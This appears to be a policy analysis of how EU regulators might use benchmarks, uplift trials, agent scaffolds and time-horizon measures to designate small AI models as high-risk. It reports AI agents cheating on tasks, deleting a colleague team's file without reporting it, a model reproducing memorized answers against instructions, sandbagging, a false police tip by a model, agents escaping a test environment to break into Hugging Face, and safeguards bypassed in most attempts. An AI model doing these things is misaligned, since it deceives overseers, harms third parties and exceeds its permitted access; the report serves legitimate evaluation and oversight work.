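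The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses the term "relative capability assessment" for comparing a new model's scores with those of a model already assessed. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains that developers use the method mainly to clear models. If a new model consistently scores below one they have already judged safe to release, they can usually stop testing. The provider of a small model can use the same comparison to argue against designation. To support designation, a regulator needs to show that the model scores as high as one that required safeguards, and even that result provides little evidence about harm.

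Dangerous-capability tests measure the skills an attacker would need. In cybersecurity, testers can come close to the harmful act. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets toward taking control of the program. In biology, asking a model to help make a pathogen would be unsafe, so testers ask it about laboratory work instead. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of 322 such questions, expert virologists averaged about 22% in their own specialties and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

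A model that outscores virologists on a test may still be of little help to a novice in the laboratory. Testers can measure that help directly with a randomized trial that compares the success of people working with the model and people working without it, a difference called uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

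The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a large effect. With about 76 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly 9 points worse to 6 points better, and 6 extra points would nearly double the success rate. The trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A provider could still cite the result against an argument that relies on quiz scores alone, though the regulator would answer that models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

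Uplift trials give the best evidence of harm, but they take months and there is no official method for running them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which SI stands for super intelligence, is a first draft open for comment until 22 February 2027. Until NIST or another body settles on a method, a regulator that runs a trial will have to justify its own design.

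### How many tasks equivalence takes

Suppose a regulator gives the same 50 hacking tasks to a small model and to a reference model above the threshold. The small model solves 41 of them (82%) and the reference model 43 (86%). The scores look almost equal, but another 50 tasks of the same kind would have produced somewhat different ones. The usual 95% interval for the true gap is

(pS − pR) ± 1.96 × √( pS(1 − pS)/n + pR(1 − pR)/n )

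where pS and pR are the shares of tasks that the small and reference models solved, and n is the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, the part after the ± sign comes to 14 points, so the interval runs from about −18 to +10. The small model might be better than the reference model or much worse.

Finding no statistically significant difference between the models proves very little, because a small enough test finds none between almost any two models. To show equivalence, the regulator has to state a margin, the largest gap it would still call equivalent, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference fits inside it. With a margin of 10 points, the 50-task test does not show equivalence. If the models solved the same percentages of 500 tasks as they did of 50, the interval would run from about −8.5 to +0.5 points, and the test would show equivalence. At these scores, the test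 needs at least about 290 tasks to do so.

A regulator can legitimately use fewer tasks. The AI Act's definition covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so the regulator does not need to rule out that the small model is better. If it tests only whether the small model is more than 10 points worse, at the same 5% risk of error, about 200 tasks are enough. Comparing the models task by task also helps, because it narrows the interval. Suppose both models solved 38 of the 50 tasks, the reference model alone solved 5 and the small model alone solved 3. The interval would then run from −15 to +7 points, which still extends beyond the 10-point margin.

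Running a model ten times on each of 50 hacking tasks shows more precisely how reliably it solves those tasks, but the regulator's claim about hacking in general still rests on a sample of only 50 tasks. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes in one of its publications between benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, its expected performance on similar questions, and notes that the two need different calculations.

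No formula can set the margin. Ten points can be a large difference, since a drop from 86% to 76% raises a model's failure rate from 14% to 24%. The regulator should therefore explain its choice of margin, preferably by comparing it with how much models above the threshold differ from one another.

### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

The most detailed public examples of controlled testing are evaluations of Chinese open-weight models by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in NIST's latest notices). Some of these models may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put them above the EU's compute threshold, but a regulator could use the same methods on models below it.

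In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Like Ho and colleagues, it placed models and tests on a common scale. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take about 28 points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

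DeepSeek's own results showed the model matching American models about two months old, while CAISI's showed it about eight months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them used non-public tasks. It gave every model the same software tools and budgets, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its own setup was not holding the model back. Those choices address most of the objections a court would raise about reliability.

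CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a standard error for each score, so the equivalence test can be applied to a real model. The table compares GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, using a margin of 10 points and treating the errors as independent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | 95% interval for the gap | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
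| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | −5 to +6 | Yes |
| FrontierScience (harder science problems) | 74.5% | 79.5% | −13 to +3 | Not shown |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | −17 to −1 | Not shown |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | −31 to −7 | Not shown |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on V8) | 21.4% | 38.1% | −19 to −14 | No |

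A regulator could have declared GLM-5.2 equivalent based on the science questions alone, but would have cleared it based on ExploitBench alone. The choice of reference model matters as much as the choice of benchmark. On the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 9 points and GPT-5.5 by 31, although both are leading American models.

The ExploitBench interval is probably too narrow. It rests on 41 flaws in a single program, and the small standard error most likely reflects repeated runs on those flaws, not how much the score would change with different software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks later by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark. That differs from the earlier score by more than twice the standard error CAISI had reported, and a provider could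 reasonably ask what had changed.

This joint assessment tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The testers also ran Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

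One successful attack on the test network is enough to prove that the model can carry out such an attack, but not that it can do so reliably. The network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected organizations but is weak evidence of danger to a bank.

Britain's AISI has also measured the gap in months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched a model almost seven months older, but AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. A four-month lag would count as equivalence if the law allows comparison with any model above the compute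 threshold, provided that Opus 4.6 is above it, but not if the law requires comparison with the best models of the day.

Some CAISI results concern safeguards rather than capability. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but the test did not check whether the answers were correct. A regulator can conclude from such a result that safeguards are weak, but not that the model knows how to make a weapon.

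### The test of small models on Mythos Preview's discoveries

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fort soon reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort's company, AISLE, which uses AI to hunt for flaws in open-source software, gave the models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected the main flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, according to the summary quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. One of the eight used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

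This result is weaker evidence for designating very small models than it first appears, because AISLE had already isolated the relevant code. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the skeptics' arguments, objects that the models also received detailed context, including a description of the kind of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had to search entire programs. The essay also cites an experiment by the security company Semgrep in which even frontier models missed the flaws when they had no hints.

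False alarms are a further problem. A reader of *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out in a comment that AISLE's models flagged all 18 flawed samples but also 12 of the 18 sound ones. If a program had 1,000 sections of code and one contained a flaw, a model with those rates would find the flaw and raise about 666 false alarms. An attacker would still have to tell the real flaw from the false alarms and then build a working attack.

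Fort's reply to much of this is the essay's main argument, that the advantage lies in the system around the model. Software could divide a large program into pieces, feed each to a cheap model and check the results. That may well be right, but then the evidence concerns the whole system, and a regulator would have to test a small model inside one. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication, by Vidoc Security, which did pair models with a coding agent, but it used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it provides no evidence about small models.

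A regulator could settle most of the dispute by giving a small model and a reference model the same complete programs without hints. The test would include corrected versions of the code to measure false alarms, and would count only working attacks as full successes. Until someone runs such a test, AISLE's result is a good reason to investigate small models but weak evidence for designating one as high-risk.

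### Why scores come out too high or too low

Contamination, in which a model has seen test questions or their answers during training, inflates scores and is hard to avoid when tests use public software. The security company Irregular asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. A model that remembers the original code can find such a flaw by comparing the two versions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, and the model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when testers forbade it.

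Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models, so contamination can also inflate the reference model's score and make a small model look worse by comparison. Fresh or private tasks reduce the problem whichever model's score is inflated. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on CAISI's private PortBench. The two tests cover different kinds of programming, which may explain part of the difference, but a provider whose model is alleged to be high-risk based on a public score should ask for a private test.

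Saturated tests, on which every model scores near 100%, hide differences in capability. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored 97.8% and 95.0% on a set of high-school competition mathematics problems, but 21.4% and 57.2% on ExploitBench. The mathematics scores would fall within almost any equivalence margin. Regulators should discard a test once the reference models approach the maximum score, even if the test is well known and passed every other check.

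Weak elicitation lowers scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a special prompt that Z.ai recommended. AISI says its setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best from them. Testers can also leave out tools and repeated attempts that a real attacker would use. Refusals also lower scores. CAISI switched off the external filters on the American models to measure their full ability, but it left the refusals trained into every model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those refusals, so CAISI's scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum for what such models can do. A model may also underperform deliberately, which testers call sandbagging, so a low score alone doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

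Results from a sound test can go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. The newer model's card, *GLM-5.3*, says that both share the same base model and that every gain came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting software flaws, and its hacking skill grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Within two months, a designation file built on GLM-5.2 would no longer have described Z.ai's latest model, and neither would CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models.

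Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its tests cover safeguards, which a comparison of capabilities leaves out.

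Developers can also try to reduce the skill itself by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose a model scores 80% on a hacking test after such filtering, but would have scored 90% without it, and its predecessor scored 30%. Filtering doubles the model's failure rate but removes only a sixth of its gain over the predecessor. The provider could cite the 10-point fall as evidence of a sincere effort at mitigation. A regulator would care more about the remaining 80% score, and about whether others could restore the missing material by further training, as Black and colleagues partly did with the genome model Evo 2.

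### Turning capability into a legal category

Deciding whether a model is general-purpose takes different evidence from deciding whether it might pose systemic risk. Experts working with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, addressed both decisions. To establish generality, a tester needs many unrelated kinds of task, and one poor result matters little. To establish systemic risk, the tester has to compare the model with the strongest ones on tasks hard enough to separate them. Excellent hacking scores, for example, could support a finding of systemic risk but would contribute almost nothing to a finding of generality.

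The Commission has not announced a score at which a model would count as having high-impact capabilities. Publishing one would make decisions easier to predict, but developers could train toward the score or stay just below it. Any fixed list of tests would also become outdated, so the Commission would have to replace tests as well as raise the required scores. Bommasani and colleagues recommended this kind of flexibility for thresholds in general. Recital 111 recognizes that people may understand a model's full abilities only after it is on the market, so a capability classification made before release can only be provisional.

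### What tests can prove at each level

Each of the four levels of proof calls for different test evidence, and each leaves the provider a different reply.

| Level of proof | Test evidence that could support it | Provider's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect | A public score close to that of a model above the threshold, or an outside experiment such as AISLE's | The model had memorized the answers or received hints |
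| Rebuttable presumption | A score that the law has named in advance | The model does much worse on fresh tasks |
| Reasoned finding | A controlled government test of the exact version, with enough private tasks and named reference models | The comparison was unequal, or the regulator chose the margin after seeing the results |
| Proof to a court | The same, plus working attacks or a trial that shows uplift | Equally capable models with equally weak safeguards are already available |

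A public score should be enough to open an inquiry, especially when it comes from the developer's own announcement. DeepSeek's claim to match models that were two months old would have justified a closer look, but when CAISI examined the model, it put the lag at eight months. A decision based on the claim alone would have been wrong. It would probably also have failed the EU courts' requirement of complete evidence, because companies choose which results to publish. No law in force bases a presumption on a benchmark score. The NSA's classified benchmarks come closest, but they have only voluntary consequences.

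A reasoned finding needs a controlled test, and the CAISI evaluations are a good model for one. However, the European Commission would find it harder to use CAISI's results directly. When the US Commerce Department announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's release. A Chinese provider would quote that in court as evidence of bias. CAISI's fixed choice of benchmarks is a fair defence of its method, but the Commission would be safer repeating the key tests itself, which it has the power to do after an alert from its scientific panel.

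The provider can challenge the results by asking for a retest on new tasks, naming the tools and settings the tests should have used, or showing that a reference model was tested under more generous conditions. If the Commission relies on a 50-task comparison, the provider can calculate the confidence interval to show how uncertain the result is. A low score from the provider's own tests will carry less weight than a high one from the regulator's, because poor elicitation can produce a low score, whereas a working attack on new code is hard to attribute to a flaw in the test. A provider with a good case should therefore give independent testers full access to the model, including a version with its refusals removed, so that they can look for the dangerous ability.

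## Agent scaffolds and autonomy as evidence

A language model on its own only produces text. To break into a network or run an experiment, it needs an agent scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A scaffold can greatly change a test result while adding little or nothing to training compute. A regulator that wants to designate a model below the compute threshold therefore has to choose a scaffold to test it in and work out how much of the result comes from the model.

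### How a scaffold works

The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a plan and requests a tool, for example to run a program it has just written. The scaffold runs the program and adds the output, including any error message, to the text the model reads next. The model revises its plan and tries again until it finishes or uses up its budget. More elaborate scaffolds also store notes for the model, check its work or divide a task among several copies of it.

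Agent scaffolds can improve a model's performance without changing its parameters. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which makes a Claude model a far better programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 also performs much better with tools than without them.

The loop does use inference compute, which is the computation a model performs when it runs. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds attach no duties to it. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data with a model, but no threshold covers the compute people use to run a finished model. A user who pays for more of it can therefore get more out of a small model without moving the model closer to a threshold.

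### What repeated attempts add

If a model has a probability p of succeeding each time it tries a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 10% chance per attempt becomes about 65% over ten attempts and 95% over 29.

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that hacking usually gives a clear signal of success, such as access to a hidden file. Biology often gives no such signal, because a wrong laboratory protocol can look as plausible as a right one. Someone with ten protocols may therefore have to run ten experiments.

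The target also has to allow another try. Wei and colleagues contrast a program that attackers can copy and attack as many times as they like with a login page that locks accounts after several failures. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of locking the attacker out permanently. The chance of success is about 28% over five planned attempts, and it stays below one in three no matter how many attempts the attacker plans.

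Repeated attempts at a task are not independent, because a model tends to fail on the same tasks each time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, for an average success rate of about 50%. Ten independent attempts with a 50% chance of success would almost always include a success, but on these tasks extra attempts would raise the share solved only to about two-thirds.

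The true ceiling may be somewhat higher. METR runs each task six times, and a model that solves a task one time in ten will fail all six runs 53% of the time. A regulator that records such a task as beyond the model's ability would underestimate what an attacker could do with 30 attempts.

### How much scaffolds have added

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) expresses the gains from scaffolds and similar techniques as equivalent increases in training compute. If a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score with a technique, and would have needed C′ FLOP to reach that score without the technique, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. Most of the techniques it reviews had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Any extra training usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run.

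Davidson and colleagues give the example of LATS, a scaffold that lets a model explore many possible next steps and return to the promising ones. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 with simple prompts on a programming test. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the scaffold improved performance by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. The scaffold also used about 80 times as much inference compute.

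A gain of 5 would let a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP perform like one at the EU's threshold, but only on the task in question. A regulator could not simply multiply a model's training compute by such a figure. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, had little confidence in the individual estimates, and considered some of them implausible. For one mathematics test, their method gave a gain of 1.2 million. Their review also predates reasoning models, so prompting a model to reason at length probably adds less now than it did in 2023.

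The larger difficulty for a designation is that a model above the threshold can use the same scaffold. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques work only once a model is large enough, so a scaffold can widen the gap between a small model and a large one. A designation file cannot show that the two models are equivalent if the small model was tested in an excellent scaffold and the reference model in a poor one.

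Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker with very little money could improve a small open-weight model. They used a programming version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, whose original training took around 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The attacker could use no stronger model and no outside expertise. They tried five methods:

- running the model again after a failure
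- allowing it more steps per attempt
- having it rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- training it on its own successful attempts
- having it redesign its own workflow

The model originally solved 58% of 36 hacking puzzles from a high-school competition in a single attempt. Within the budget, the best method, rewriting the instructions, raised that to over 81%. Training on successful attempts also helped, although the researchers had only 33 of them. Eight hours on such a chip is at most about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which would be negligible next to the model's training compute even if all of it counted.

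The puzzles were easy, though, and there were only 36 of them. Part of the gain came from comparing many attempts with one, so an attacker with a single chance at a live network would gain less. Each extra dollar also helped less as the budget grew. The experiment shows that testing a bare open-weight model can badly understate what a user with $36 could do with it, but not that the small model caught up with larger ones.

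For the models of 2026, the claim that good scaffolds make small models dangerous rests more on argument than on measurement. Ansari suggests, with illustrative figures, that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly and reasons for longer. Fort's argument about cheap models inside a good system is also untested. One piece of evidence counts against the claim. According to a commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR compared its own scaffolds with Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial scaffolds, and found no significant difference. If that is right, a competent scaffold provides most of the available gain, at least for large models on METR's tasks.

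### Which version of the model to assess

A regulator could test a small model in three configurations, and each invites a different objection.

| What the regulator tests | What the provider could foresee | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model, without tools | Everything, since it can run the same test | Understates what users can do with free software |
| The provider's own product | Everything, since it chose the tools | Misses scaffolds that other people build, and some providers release only the model |
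| The model in the best scaffold a capable outsider could build | Ordinary tools and published methods, but not new inventions | Makes the provider answer for someone else's software |

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists autonomy and access to tools among its criteria, so the Commission can consider more than the bare model. Testing the provider's product is fair to the provider, but it would favor a company that publishes a capable model and leaves others to add the tools. Testing the model with scaffolds built by third parties comes closest to the danger that designation is meant to address. This is the best choice as long as the regulator uses only scaffolds that the provider could reasonably have expected.

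A stated budget is one way to set that limit. Wei and colleagues note that American liability law may require companies to consider foreseeable modifications of their models, and that California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered versions fine-tuned with up to a set amount of compute. A regulator could similarly limit testers to a few hundred dollars of compute, public tools and methods published by the date of the test. A provider would find it hard to argue that $36 of work by a stranger was unforeseeable, but it could reasonably object to a scaffold that took a government laboratory six months to build.

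The scaffold should not supply the dangerous skill. Wei and colleagues excluded outside knowledge because it would have obscured how much the model contributed to the risk. A regulator can check this by putting a much weaker model into the same scaffold. Suppose that, in the scaffold, the small model solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks and a reference model solves 75%. If the weak model still solves 65%, most of the ability lies in the scaffold, and designating the small model would achieve little. If the weak model solves only 15%, the small model is supplying the skill.

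Designation imposes duties for the future and does not hold a provider responsible for what others have done, so the complaint about blame is weaker than it sounds. A provider's liability for damage that someone else caused with a modified model is a separate question, with its own rules on causation. Designation still costs money, and an outsider could trigger it by publishing a better scaffold a year after the model's release. The regulator should therefore give the provider time to comply and not penalize it for the period before the scaffold existed.

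If a model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider can also watch for dangerous scaffolds and block them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models on a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards disabled and notes that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The regulator should test a closed small model with safeguards off to measure its ability, and again with them on to measure how much of that ability the public can reach. For an open-weight model, the test with safeguards off is enough because users can remove them.

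Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the capability level currently considered dangerous, in case someone later finds a better technique. This is sensible advice for a company deciding when to tighten security, but it is a weak ground for designation under the AI Act. Article 51 requires a model to have equivalent capabilities or impact, and a predicted improvement does not meet that requirement.

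### Measuring autonomy by the length of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of autonomy. METR hires skilled professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on a set of tasks. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks in a suitable scaffold. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long the model works.

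METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time a task takes, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8. On a task that takes a person eight hours, GPT-5 would then succeed about 26% of the time. A regulator should therefore ask for the whole curve. An attacker who can retry may be content with a 26% chance, whereas someone who wants an agent to run unsupervised would care more about the 80% horizon.

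Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

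Small models get much less attention. In the changes METR logged up to May 2026, the latest open-weight model was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Small models' horizons can be roughly estimated from the lag of six to twelve months that Epoch AI found in 2025 for models that fit on a gaming graphics card. If the best horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a model six months behind would have a horizon of about 13 hours, and one twelve months behind about 4 hours. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the 2025 lag still holds and is no longer for multi-step work than for the general benchmarks Epoch AI used. They could help a regulator choose which models to test, but a designation would need a direct measurement.

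### How far to trust a time horizon

METR's time horizon estimates are very uncertain for the strongest models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about 13 months of frontier progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, is wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR has many tasks that take an hour or two, so it could measure a small model with a horizon in that range more precisely than the model a regulator wants to compare it with.

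Time horizon estimates also depend on choices made during the analysis. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Such an error affects all models tested on the same tasks similarly, so the ratio between two models' horizons is more reliable than either horizon alone. A regulator should use the ratio of a small model's horizon to a reference model's instead of a fixed limit in hours.

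The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A provider could cite this result if a regulator relied on a small model's rapid growth at short time horizons.

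Horizons also describe tidy tasks with answers that software can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

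These are good reasons not to read a 40-hour horizon as a week of ordinary office work. They help a provider less when the feared harm is a cyberattack, because an attacker's progress is usually easy to check. They are stronger against the claim that a model could run a long covert operation, in which many decisions depend on judgment.

### Ability and tendency

A time horizon measures what a model can do, not how often it does things its users would not have accepted. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, for 20 models across 25 ordinary scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

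Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line of faster and cheaper models, cheated in 62.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. The closed model Grok 4.7 cheated more often than those open-weight models, at 50.9%.

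A high cheating rate cannot make a weak model equivalent to a strong one, so it does little to meet the AI Act's central test. It matters more for the link between ability and harm, because a model that misbehaves unprompted can cause serious damage without a malicious user. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends this inference to higher-stakes settings. An Anthropic study from August, mentioned by InternetUA, provides some support, as models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. According to The Decoder, AISI has also warned that the consequences could grow with a model's ability even if it cheats no more often.

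Cheating rates depend heavily on the setting, however. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared their work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A provider whose model did badly on one test could fairly ask the regulator to repeat it with the instructions and number of agents that customers use.

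Testers also disagree about how much cheating there is. Kouremetis notes that NIST found it in only 0.3% of its logs for a similar set of hacking tasks. NIST describes its figures as what its detection tool found, not as absolute claims about any model, while AISI treats its detected rates as lower bounds. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) tries to avoid the problem by building detectable opportunities to cheat into each task, so that software can record whether the model took one.

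A model's tendency to cheat also distorts measurements of its ability. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In June 2026, METR could not reliably estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of similar behavior. A regulator that counts cheated passes will overstate what a small model can do, unless the cheating itself required hacking skill.

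### What a single incident proves

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in July Claude Haiku 4.5, from its line of smallest models, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact of this and similar incidents minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

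The incident shows that the model could take an unwanted action on a real website and that Anthropic's monitoring missed it for weeks. It is almost no evidence of dangerous ability, since filling in a web form is easy. The rate of such actions also can't be estimated without the number of runs. One event in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%. For one event in a million runs, the range is a thousand times lower.

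A single incident can be much stronger evidence when the act is difficult. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. That one success shows that the agents, with the tools they had, could break into a real company's systems. The regulator would still need the logs to establish which model did what and whether the agents had help that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

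Collections of incident reports are useful mainly as leads. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, and labels them as unverified. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe and about four in five negligible or minor. People rarely post about agents that behaved well, and a popular model will collect more complaints than an obscure one. Regulators therefore cannot use the total to estimate a failure rate or rank models, but they could use several independent reports of the same failure to decide what to test.

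### Autonomy at the four levels of proof

The Haiku incident, a cheating rate like Gemini 3.8 Flash's, or a public demonstration of a small model in a new scaffold should each raise enough suspicion of danger for a regulator to open an inquiry and ask for logs.

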